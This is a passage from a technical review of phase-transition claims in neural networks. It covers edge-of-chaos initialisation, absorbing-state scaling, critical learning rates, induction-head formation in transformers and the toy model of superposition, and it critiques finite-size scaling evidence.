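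The calculation takes width to infinity, which makes the layer-to-layer rule exact, and depth to infinity, which lets $\rho$ reach its final value. In these limits, the final $\rho$ is exactly zero up to the boundary, then changes continuously from zero with an abrupt change in slope, so this is a continuous phase transition in the strict sense.

### Why the starting point affects training

Gradient descent needs a usable gradient in every layer. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by the same factor, $\chi_1$, as it travels back from the output. Over 100 layers, $\chi_1 = 0.9$ shrinks it to about 0.003 per cent of its original size, and $\chi_1 = 1.1$ multiplies it by about 14,000. At the boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$ and its size doesn't change. Forward signals are also affected. Far from the boundary, the correlation between the signals from two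 inputs ends up at the same value in deep layers for almost any pair, so the output no longer depends on how similar the inputs were.

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can be trained only if information about its input can pass through it. They trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs. With both data sets, training succeeded when the depth was not much larger than $\xi$. The boundary comes from a calculation, but the evidence for its connection with training comes from these experiments.

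Dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen units, replaces the transition with a crossover. Two copies of one input lose different units and come out different, so $\rho = 0$ can no longer persist. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that any amount of dropout makes the final $\rho$ positive everywhere and keeps $\xi$ finite. A weak external field has a similar effect on a magnet.

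### The comparison with absorbing phase transitions

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, compare the edge of chaos with a known family of transitions involving absorbing states, which a system can enter but not leave. In an epidemic, for example, once nobody is infected, nobody can catch the disease. Similarly, once two signals in a deep network become identical, they stay identical in all later layers. Depth corresponds to time, and $\rho$ corresponds to the infected share of the population.

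Close to the critical value $\sigma_c$ of $\sigma_w$, an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation function such as tanh approximately obeys

$$\frac{d\rho}{dl} = \gamma(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)\,\rho - \kappa\rho^2,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are constants that Tamai and colleagues calculate. Above $\sigma_c$, the final value is $\rho = \gamma(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)/\kappa$, so $\rho$ grows in proportion to the distance from the critical point. The depth scale is inversely proportional to that distance. In the usual notation the exponents are $\beta = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, the same as in the simplest theory of absorbing transitions. (The magnetisation grows as a square root instead, because the magnet's up-down symmetry rules out a squared term in the corresponding equation.) At the critical point itself, $\rho$ falls as $1/(\kappa l)$. For ReLU networks, which have a kink in the activation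 function, it falls as $1/l^2$.

Tamai and colleagues tested the effect of finite size, using the width $n$ as the size variable. They passed two perpendicular inputs through tanh networks 50 to 400 units wide, all set to the infinite-width critical point, and averaged $\rho$ over 10,000 random networks. When they plotted $n\rho$ against $l/n$, the curves for all the widths coincided. They explain this by adding a term $-\mu\rho/n$ to the equation, with $\mu \approx 0.66$ from a fit and $\kappa \approx 0.23$ from the theory. With these values, the corrected equation puts $\rho$ about 30 per cent below the infinite-width prediction for a wide network with as many layers as units per layer.

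This is good evidence about how width matters at the critical point, although the widths span only a factor of eight. Because all the networks have the same $\sigma_w$, the collapse does not test whether the change from order to chaos sharpens. Tamai and colleagues also measured how fast a tiny difference between signals grows over 100,000 layers. At a width of 50, the growth rate was close to the infinite-width prediction, but in very narrow networks, differences shrank at every weight variance.

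Caesar explains why earlier work disagreed about where the boundary lies at finite width. Suppose that each layer multiplies the squared distance between two signals by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The squared distance averaged over many networks stays constant, but in most networks it shrinks, typically by 1 per cent every two layers. A typical network therefore needs a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory suggests to preserve distances. For tanh units with a bias variance of 0.05, the shift in $\sigma_w^2$ is about $8/N$. The critical point for the average shifts in the opposite direction, but both critical points converge to the same boundary as the width grows.

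On the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient in a network 64 units wide falls to 8 per cent of its original value 96 layers below the output. On the corrected boundary, it falls only to 83 per cent. Caesar used the correction to choose starting weights for networks of this width. Shallow networks with these weights were slightly more accurate than those with standard starting weights, and deep networks were much more accurate.

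For convolutional networks, in which each unit receives signals only from nearby units, the evidence is less direct. Tamai and colleagues compare them with directed percolation, a model of something that spreads between neighbours and can die out. They took the model's exponents from earlier work (in one dimension $\beta \approx 0.28$ and $\nu \approx 1.73$) and chose the critical weight setting that made their curves collapse onto one another. The curves collapse reasonably well, with some deviation near the critical point, so the data are compatible with directed percolation. But they did not measure the exponents independently, and each comparison used a single network size.

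*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) studies how tanh units saturate at different points along the boundary, and suggests that starting at the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. Tamai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the product of $\kappa$ and the depth $L$. In the very wide networks they analyse, training depends on a fixed table of similarities between inputs. If $\kappa L$ is too small, all inputs look nearly the same and training is slow. If it is too large, all pairs of different inputs look equally similar, and the output for a new input hardly depends on that input.

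### Crossing the boundary by mixing activation functions

Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, use a different control parameter. They assign each unit one of two activation functions at random and keep the assignment fixed. A fraction $p$ of the units use Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and the rest use tanh. The biases are zero, and the weight variance is adjusted for each $p$ so that very small signals keep their size. The variance $q$ of a small signal then changes from one layer to the next as

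$$q_{l+1} \approx q_l + a(p)\,q_l^2.$$

The coefficient $a(p)$ is −2 for pure tanh, which makes signals shrink, and 3/4 for pure Swish, which makes them grow. It passes through zero at $p = 32/35$, or about 0.91.

Lesser and Chowdhury treat depth as the system size. This works for small signals because, in the approximate solution $q_L = q_0/(1 - a\,q_0 L)$, the output close to the critical fraction $p_c$ depends on $p$ and $L$ only through $(p - p_c)L$. The change therefore sharpens in proportion to depth, with $\nu = 1$. In simulations with networks 500 units wide, the curves cross and collapse as expected, and the growth rate of small differences changes sign at the same fraction.

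The exact value of 0.91 holds only for vanishingly small inputs, however. The crossing is at about 0.89 for inputs with a variance of 0.05 and at 0.83 for a variance of 1, so at ordinary input sizes the transition point depends on the input as well as the network. Depth is also more like time than system size here, since each layer applies the same rule again.

After training, networks with two hidden layers of 64 units did best at an intermediate $p$, both on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. This is only weak evidence that the transition affects learning, because, as Lesser and Chowdhury point out, a network much shallower than the depth scale behaves as if it were critical at any $p$.

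### A critical step size and a critical time

The edge of chaos is a property of the starting weights, which training then changes. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* analyses a transition that occurs during training, in a model simple enough to solve. The student is an $N \times D$ matrix $W$ that turns $D$ inputs into $N$ outputs, and it starts with random entries of variance $\sigma_W^2/D$. The teacher is a matrix $W^* = uv^T$ built from two vectors of length 1. With unlimited data and step size $\epsilon$ (the learning rate), the student after $t$ steps is

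$$W_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\,W_0 + \big[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\big]\,W^*.$$

Training shrinks the random part and strengthens the signal. The order parameter is the squared overlap $q^2$ between the teacher's vector $u$ and the leading eigenvector of $W_tW_t^T$. In the limit of large $N$ and $D$ with $r = N/D$ fixed, this overlap is zero until an eigenvalue separates from the random bulk, which is the BBP transition again. For step sizes between 0 and 1, the critical step size for a single update and the critical time for repeated updates are

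$$\epsilon_c = \frac{r^{1/4}\sigma_W}{1 + r^{1/4}\sigma_W}, \qquad t_c = -\frac{\ln\big(1 + r^{1/4}\sigma_W\big)}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma_W = 1$, the critical step size is about 0.457. After one update, $q^2$ is 0 with a step size of 0.45, but it is 0.33 with a step size of 0.5 and 0.74 with 0.6. With smaller steps, the eigenvalue separates later, at $t_c \approx 5.8$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $t_c \approx 61$ for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

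The paper checks its calculated critical step size at finite size, using Binder cumulants of $q^2$ for $N = 128$, 256, 512 and 1,024. The four curves cross at a single step size, which matches the calculated value, and collapse onto one curve after rescaling. Because $q^2$ is never negative, the usual reference values for the cumulant need checking. At very small step sizes, the leading eigenvector points in a random direction and the cumulant, as the paper defines it, is about −2.9. Well above the transition, it approaches 2/3. These values are far enough apart to distinguish the two phases easily, and the crossing supports the calculation.

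This is a strict transition in the overlap, but the loss falls smoothly through $t_c$ because the distance between $W_t$ and $W^*$ is multiplied by $1-\epsilon$ at every step. The critical step size also does not separate successful from unsuccessful training in this model, because training with any step size between 0 and 1 eventually passes its critical time and converges to the teacher. Training diverges when the step size exceeds 2, the stability limit of the algorithm.

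The paper also reports training a network with 256 hidden units to estimate people's ages from photographs. The error was low only for a limited range of step sizes and starting variances. In that range, runs from different random starts developed similar leading directions in their first-layer weights. The resemblance to the solved model is encouraging, but these experiments did not test how the change depends on network size.

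### When the number of examples stands in for length

The scaling analysis most open to dispute comes from Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout, a form of random pruning, and varied the dropout rate separately in training and testing. They varied the number of training examples $N$ from 10,000 to 60,000 and fitted the test loss to a power law, $N^\alpha$. They distinguish three phases by the exponent $\alpha$. More data lowers the loss in "eumentia", raises it in "dementia", and makes little difference in "amentia", where the training dropout is too strong for learning.

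With a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different $N$ cross at a testing dropout rate $p$ of about 0.6. Pan and colleagues interpret the crossing as a transition similar to the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless (BKT) transition of two-dimensional magnets, in which the correlation length diverges faster than any power law. They treat $N$ as the length of the system and collapse the curves by plotting the loss against $(p - p_c)(\ln N)^{1/\sigma}$. They also try the conventional form, $(p - p_c)N^{1/\nu}$. A reduced $\chi^2$ near 1 would mean that the collapse is as good as the error bars allow.

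| training dropout | fitted $\sigma$ | $\chi^2$, BKT-like form | $\chi^2$, conventional form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 184 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 188 | 181 |

Neither form fits within the error bars. Pan and colleagues write that the BKT-like form fits better on average, but these values average 124 for it and 123 for the conventional form. The data cannot distinguish the two forms because the range of $N$ is narrow. For a training dropout of 0.1, increasing $N$ from 10,000 to 60,000 examples stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of about 1.25 under either form.

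The collapse does not require a critical point at all. Suppose that the exponent $\alpha$ changes smoothly with $p$ and passes through zero at $p_c$, with slope $k$. Near that point the loss is

$$A\,N^{\alpha(p)} \approx A\,e^{k(p-p_c)\ln N}.$$

If $A$ varies slowly, the curves cross at $p_c$ and collapse when plotted against $(p-p_c)\ln N$, which is the BKT-like form with $\sigma = 1$. The fitted values of $\sigma$ lie between 0.8 and 1.1, with uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.4. If this power law held for any amount of data, the loss in the limit of unlimited data would jump from zero to infinity at $p_c$, even though the exponent would pass smoothly through zero. The exact-match score for infinitely long answers has a similar artificial jump.

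A fair size variable counts the components whose joint behaviour is supposed to change, and increasing it should give a larger system of the same kind. Spins in a magnet and units in a layer meet this condition. The number of examples can be part of a valid limit if it grows along with the network, as in the binary perceptron. Pan and colleagues instead keep the network fixed and add data, which in the Bayesian picture resembles cooling a magnet of fixed size. A limit of unlimited data can still produce a singularity, just as zero temperature can, but the examples are separate images with no distances between them, so nothing corresponds to a correlation length that could be compared with $N$. (Studies of grokking that use task size face a similar question.)

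Width is a better candidate for the size variable. Pan and colleagues report that the boundary between eumentia and amentia sharpens as the hidden layers grow from 100 to 200 units, but they did not attempt a collapse using width.

### Why a power law is not enough

Pan and colleagues chose the BKT-like form because the loss falls as a power of $N$. They compare this with the power-law correlations in the low-temperature phase of a BKT magnet. Other work also treats power laws as a sign that a network is "at criticality". Power laws appear at critical points, but they have many other causes.

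In the mixed networks of Lesser and Chowdhury, for example, the signal variance falls as $1/(2l)$ with pure tanh units and also follows a power law at other mixing fractions below the critical fraction $p_c$. The power law does not show where $p_c$ lies, because the weight variance is tuned at every fraction to keep very small signals unchanged. In an ordinary tanh network with biases, $\rho$ follows a power law only on the edge of chaos, so the change from exponential to power law identifies the critical point. On either side it follows an exponential, with a depth scale that diverges as the network nears that edge.

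A power law can also come from a change of variable. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* sketches how this could produce the heavy-tailed spectra that researchers often find in trained weights. In directions where the loss surface has small curvature $h$, training noise makes the weights fluctuate by an amount $\lambda$ proportional to $1/h^2$. If the density of curvatures near zero is proportional to $h$, the density of large $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-2}$. This argument, which the paper calls highly heuristic, gives a power law without tuning any parameter to a critical value.

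The absence of a power law is equally weak evidence. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), a review, cites a study that found that the activation frequencies of neurons in classical deep networks do not follow a power law and concluded that the critical state does not arise spontaneously. But in wide random networks, the summed inputs to neurons in each layer follow a bell curve whether or not the network is at the edge of chaos. A test based on the activity of single neurons would probably miss that transition, because the power law appears in how the correlation between two signals changes with depth.

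## Induction heads: from "phase change" to a calculated transition

Induction heads appear suddenly while a language model trains, and many later claims about phase transitions in such models refer to this event. The original evidence shows much about what changes inside the network. Whether that change is a phase transition in the strict sense is a separate question. In 2026, theorists calculated a transition for one half of the mechanism.

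### Two heads in successive layers

Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, alternate layers of attention heads with layers of ordinary artificial neurons. At each position $a$ in a text, an attention head computes a score $s_{ab}$ for every position $b$ it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$G_{ab} = \frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{\sum_c e^{s_{ac}}}.$$

This conversion is the softmax function. The head's output at position $a$ is the information at the other positions, averaged with these weights. If 25 positions have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.04. Raising one score by 3 increases its weight to 0.46.

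An induction head completes the pattern [A][B]...[A] with [B], whatever A and B are. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends mostly to the position just before and copies the token there. After that layer, the position that holds B also holds a record that A came before it. The induction head compares the current token, A, with these records, attends mostly to the position that holds B, and raises the predicted probability of B. A single layer of ordinary attention can't do this, because the attention score between two positions depends only on what they already contain, and before the first layer the position of B contains nothing about A.

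### The evidence of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, with one run for each. The models had between one and 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights. The researchers measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token is typically about 1.5 times higher at the later position.)

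Induction heads formed in the same window. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues fed the models a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The loss also fell faster for a short stretch, leaving a bump in the curve. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "the Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

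The paper calls this "the phase change" and describes it as "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". Later work often uses firmer wording. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hypothesis of an "Induction Head Phase Transition" to Olsson and colleagues.

Olsson and colleagues were careful to separate causal from correlational evidence, and most of the causal evidence comes from small models:

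| evidence | small models (1 to 6 layers) | full-scale models (4 to 40 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| heads and in-context learning change together (correlational) | 200 snapshots per run | 14 or 15 snapshots per run |
| an altered architecture shifts both (intervention) | one and two layers | not tried |
| removing a head reduces in-context learning (causal) | yes | not tried |
| the weights reveal the mechanism | only in models without neuron layers | not achieved |
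| heads that copy also do more abstract tasks (plausibility) | – | a few examples |

The altered architecture let each head blend the description of a position with that of the position before it. This does what a previous-token head would otherwise do, so one layer should be enough for induction. With this architecture, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

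For causal evidence, the researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one head from a saved model and measuring the effect. In small models without neuron layers, they attribute almost all in-context learning to induction heads. In models with neuron layers, they consider the ablations only suggestive of how much the heads contribute, because attention and neurons can interact. They also note that the correlations cannot rule out another explanation, that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general and induction heads are just one result.

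### Interventions during training

Removing a single head from a trained model can understate the head's importance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images from two labelled examples, and found that several heads learned to do the same job. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98 per cent. Removal also shows only that the trained model needs the head, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

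Testing the role of induction head formation requires intervening during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32 per cent of the total. The model was far worse than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect.

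The abrupt rise in the in-context learning score disappeared, but the altered model kept much of its ability to learn in context. On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and capitals, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal model 20.6. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the score of Olsson and colleagues using only tokens that copying cannot predict, and even the normal model then showed no sudden jump. The main comparison uses only one run of each model, but it suggests that the 2022 score mostly tracks copying and that the abrupt change is in something narrower than in-context learning as a whole.

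Singh and colleagues instead fixed parts of the circuit in their finished form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. With nothing fixed, the loss had a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. When they fixed everything needed to find the matching example, the network learned to copy its label along a smooth curve with no plateau. When they fixed the copying and the whole first layer, the network learned the matching almost as smoothly. The drop therefore seems to come from learning several interdependent parts together, which also produces plateaus in much simpler networks.

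### Why the 2022 result is not a transition claim in the strict sense

Experiments of this kind identify which parts cause a change, whereas evidence for a phase transition comes from how the change behaves as the system grows. Neither kind of evidence implies the other. Someone could know the state of every spin in a ring of ten and still mistake its alignment for a phase, and researchers can locate a transition from a crossing of Binder cumulants without learning which weights are responsible.

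The 2022 study has plausible order parameters, since the induction scores and the in-context learning score take clearly different values before and after the change. But the horizontal axis is training time, and Olsson and colleagues propose no limit and do not test whether the change sharpens as models get larger. Their full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion weights, an excellent range for such a test. The change falls in roughly the same window in all of them, with no sign of narrowing. However, they saved these models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains about one snapshot, too few to measure a width. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, but within each series they differ only in depth, from one layer to six.

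The timing also varies between transformers. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined saved checkpoints of three models with about a billion active weights each. Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in a model trained on one text collection, but only by 23 billion in a model trained on another. A third model already had them in its earliest available checkpoint, at 20 billion. The set of heads that makes up the "new phase" also changes during training. Of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times.

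A language model has no obvious infinite version, which is one obstacle to a literal claim of a phase transition. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, make this point about the models that researchers usually reverse-engineer, and analyse a simpler one with a clear limit. A single attention layer learns from $n$ examples whose tokens are vectors of $d$ numbers, and $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $n/d$ fixed. As $n/d$ increases, the lowest point of the training loss can switch from a solution that attends by position to one that attends by content. Attention can therefore have a calculable transition, but neither solution is an induction head.

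### A landscape for the previous-token head

Lavie and colleagues apply a similar approach to the previous-token half of the induction circuit. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$. The correct output at each position is the token before it, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. The control parameter is $P$, the number of training sequences. The network has one attention layer with one head.

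Apart from the previous position, the task gives no position special treatment. This symmetry suggests describing the whole table of attention weights with two numbers:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a table filled with ones and $G^*$ has a 1 for each position's predecessor and 0 elsewhere. The order parameters are $c_1$, the strength of uniform attention to the whole sequence, and $c_G$, the strength of attention to the previous token. Lavie and colleagues calculate the posterior probability of each pair of values by adding up over all the weights that produce it. The negative logarithm of this probability, $S(c_1, c_G)$, plays the part of the free energy. It has a cost term, because few weight settings under the starting distribution produce strong attention, and a gain term, which grows with $P$ because the right attention pattern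 fits the data better.

To leading order, $S$ is the product of $\chi L$ and a function of the order parameters. When the network's width goes to infinity first and $\chi L$ then does too, the posterior concentrates at that function's minimum, and jumps or kinks can develop. The sequence length $L$ counts components, as the number of spins does in a magnet, but raising $\chi$ reduces the noise in training, and sending it to infinity resembles cooling a magnet to zero temperature. In the main experiments, $\chi$ is 30 and $L$ is 25. The limit is stated and its singularity is genuine, but part of the sharpness comes from removing noise rather than from size, as in the two-weight network with weight decay.

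### Softmax attention: a jump

With softmax, the weights at each position add up to 1, so more attention to the previous token means less to all the others and one order parameter is enough. A convenient choice is $z$, the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds the other scores. For $L = 25$ and $V = 5$, the formula of Lavie and colleagues becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{2S}{\chi L} = 0.96\,z^2 - \frac{2P}{75}\cdot\frac{w^2}{q + 6/P}.$$

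Here $w = e^z/(e^z + 24)$ is the weight on the previous token, and $q = w^2 + (1-w)^2/24$ is the sum of the squared weights. (This form sets two scale constants of the starting distribution to 1, which reproduces the thresholds that the paper gives for linear attention.) At $P = 276$ the values are:

| score advantage $z$ | weight on previous token | cost | gain | cost minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
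| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.16 | −0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.19 | 2.78 | 3.03 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.34 | 6.01 | 5.44 | 0.57 |

There are two equally deep valleys with a hump between them. The penalty grows as the square of $z$, but the gain stays small until $e^z$ is large enough to matter against the 24 other positions. The gain then rises quickly and flattens once the previous token stands out clearly. With fewer examples, the valley at nearly uniform attention is deeper. Adding examples makes the valley at larger $z$ the deeper one, and the favoured weight on the previous token jumps from about 6 to 19 per cent. It then grows smoothly to about 36 per cent at $P = 800$.

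This is a first-order transition. Lavie and colleagues place it near 300 examples and find that the threshold grows as $L\ln^2 L$ at large $L$. They conclude that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", since nothing signals the change before the deeper valley takes over from the poor one. There is indeed no warning in the attention pattern, but their formula gives the threshold in terms of the sequence length, the vocabulary and the noise, so an observer who has the theory can predict the transition.

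### Linear attention: an onset and a crossover

Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the scores, divided by $L$, directly as weights. These weights need not add up to 1 and can be negative, so both order parameters are free. Reversing the signs of both leaves $S$ unchanged.

With little data, the lowest point is at $c_1 = c_G = 0$ and the network ignores the sequence. At $P \approx 23$, this point stops being a minimum in the $c_1$ direction, and $c_1$ grows continuously from zero, as the magnetisation does below the critical temperature. The network now attends uniformly to the whole sequence, which helps because the correct token is somewhere in it and frequent tokens are better guesses than absent ones. This is a second-order transition, and it breaks the sign symmetry.

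Near $P \approx 322$, attention to the previous token grows quickly and uniform attention declines. The calculation shows that this change is a crossover, although it looks like another transition. Lavie and colleagues explain this using a simpler model with two order parameters, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and a coupling term $-J\phi_1\phi_2$ in the free energy. Once $\phi_1$ is nonzero, the coupling pushes $\phi_2$ away from zero, to about $J\phi_1/r$, where $r$ measures how strongly the rest of the free energy holds $\phi_2$ at zero. As $r$ shrinks, $\phi_2$ grows rapidly, but it is already nonzero, so there is no second transition. With $J = 0$, the model could have two separate transitions.

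So the same task, with the same kind of data on the horizontal axis, gives a first-order transition or a crossover to copying depending on whether the network applies a softmax. A single steep loss curve is not enough to tell which of the two produced it.

### How well the trained networks agree

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 values of $P$ between 1 and 800, first with Adam and then with Langevin sampling, a noisy form of gradient descent. Given enough time, Langevin sampling visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability, so it tests the Bayesian theory directly, while Adam is closer to how people train real models. With both methods, the measured order parameters follow the predicted curves closely. For linear attention, the onset of $c_1$ is less certain than the theory suggests. The calculated onset is at 23 examples, but the paper's description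 of the experiments puts it at about 100, and the tested values near 23 were 20 and 60.

The agreement between Adam and Langevin sampling is weaker support than it seems, because each Langevin run started from the solution that Adam had found. A sampler that can't cross a barrier in the available time will stay near that solution. With linear attention, some Adam runs also ended at a worse solution, and Lavie and colleagues excluded them from the comparison because of their loss. This is reasonable for testing which state is most probable under the posterior, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training reaches that state.

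With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the deepest valley. The experiments hardly test for metastability, which might have been expected here. In the formula above, the two valleys coexist only between about 266 and 296 examples, and only one of the tested values, 275, lies in that range (the neighboring values were 250 and 300). A run from random weights also starts high above both valleys and can descend into either. A better test would increase the data slowly through this range, starting each run from the previous solution, then decrease it again and look for hysteresis.

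The boundaries also moved as predicted when the sequence length and the vocabulary size were varied. In the linear case, the calculated onset of uniform attention grows roughly as $V^2$ and the crossover roughly as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. These experiments test where the changes happen, but the claim that the softmax change becomes infinitely sharp rests on the calculation, which assumes a very wide network and strong noise relative to the remaining error. Nobody has yet measured how the jump narrows as $\chi L$ increases, for instance by checking whether the gap between two humps in a histogram of $w$ empties.

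### From copying to a complete induction head

The calculation concerns a transition that occurs as the amount of data varies, while Olsson and colleagues watched single models change during training. The calculation also uses sequences of random tokens instead of language, and its network only has to copy the previous token, which is half of the induction-head circuit.

Leaving out the later head may matter more than it appears to. Lavie and colleagues supply the previous token as the correct answer, so training directly rewards the head for attending to it. In ordinary language-model training the reward is indirect, because copying the previous token becomes useful mainly when a later head reads the copy. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the natural next step and leave open whether the second layer would change the kind of transition.

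Muşat and colleagues do model both layers, as a function of training time. Their network sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and must give its label. They prove that if the weights start at zero and the data is unlimited, with a distribution that has no preferred directions, training moves the weights along only 19 directions. In experiments, three of these account for the induction head. The first controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it (the previous-token head), the second how strongly the final item attends to the matching label, and the third how strongly that label affects the output.

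With only these three numbers free to change, and some further assumptions about the inputs, Muşat and colleagues prove that the output strength emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. The network then outputs an average over the context, much like the uniform attention in the theory of Lavie and colleagues. The matching emerges next and the previous-token attention last, both after times proportional to $N^2$. In this model, the part that Lavie and colleagues isolate therefore appears last, and it depends on a training signal from the other parts.

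The $N^2$ law is a precise result about training time, and simulations agree with it, but it does not make the event a phase transition. Lavie and colleagues point out that a crossover would also have a well-defined timescale. If the loss starts to fall after $N^2$ steps and the fall lasts $N^2/10$ steps, the fall is 10 per cent as long as the wait for every $N$, and it never becomes a jump. If the fall lasts $10N$ steps, it is 10 per cent as long as the wait at $N = 100$ and 0.1 per cent as long at $N = 10{,}000$, so it approaches a jump in rescaled time as $N$ grows. The emergence time is proportional to $N^2$ in both cases.

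Muşat and colleagues date emergence to the moment when a number exceeds one half, so their result does not measure how abruptly it rises. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring the duration of the fall separately from the wait, over a wide range of context lengths. Even a jump in rescaled time would be closer to the saddle-to-saddle jumps of diagonal networks than to the first-order transition in the softmax calculation, because it would come from a lengthening plateau rather than a change in which of two minima is lower.

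## The toy model of superposition: transitions in data and transitions in training time

For induction heads, the calculated transition and the abrupt change seen in training occur in different networks. The toy model of superposition shows both kinds of change in one network with only 18 parameters, so the two can be compared directly.

### Six features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features in a network than it has dimensions to hold them. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model in 2022 to study how this happens. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analyse a version that squeezes six features into two dimensions. The network is an autoencoder, so its correct output is its own input. It computes

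$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b),$$

where $x$ is a list of six numbers, $W$ is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, and $b$ holds six biases. Each example contains exactly one feature, picked at random, with a strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1.

Each column $W_i$ is an arrow in the plane, and the network encodes feature $i$ as the point $\mu W_i$. Output $j$ is then $\mu\, W_i \cdot W_j + b_j$, or zero if that number is negative. Two features therefore don't interfere if their arrows are at least a right angle apart. Four arrows of length 1 can point to the corners of a square, in which case the network reproduces four features perfectly and loses the other two. With five or six arrows, neighbours are closer than a right angle, and each feature leaks into the outputs next to it. A negative bias suppresses the leak, but it also reduces the output for weak inputs to zero.

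Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. The pentagon has five arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, and it does not represent the sixth feature. The hexagon has six arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. From these values, one can calculate that the pentagon's average squared error is 0.016 when one of its five features is present and 0.333 when the sixth is, which gives an overall loss of 0.0687. The hexagon's error is 0.048 for every feature, which is three times the pentagon's error on the first five, but its overall loss is lower.

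### What "phase change" first meant here

The Anthropic researchers applied the term "phase change" to a smaller version of the model with two features and one dimension. They varied how rarely the features occur and how heavily the loss weights the second one. The network can ignore one of the features, or it can store both as vectors pointing in opposite directions, which works perfectly unless both features are present at once. Each arrangement has an exact formula for its loss. As the settings vary, the best arrangement switches abruptly, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink at the switch. The researchers said they meant a discontinuous change in general, not a singularity that arises in the limit of infinite size.

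The kink is still exact, as it is for two weights with weight decay, because an exact minimum corresponds to zero temperature. The result also depends on the architecture. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reproduces the sharp boundaries in ordinary networks but finds mostly blurred ones in networks that divide their inputs among specialised subnetworks.

### Free energy in singular learning theory

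Chen and colleagues vary the number of training examples, $n$, and ask which polygon the posterior favours. Their method comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for the Bayesian statistics of models in which many different weights can produce the same function. Neural networks are such models, and the standard theorems about how a posterior narrows as data accumulate do not apply to them.

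The central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how precisely the weights near a minimum have to be set. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. If the loss rises quadratically in $k$ directions and is flat in the others, the region extends about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in each of the $k$ directions, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$ and $\lambda = k/2$. A loss that rises more slowly than quadratically gives a smaller $\lambda$.

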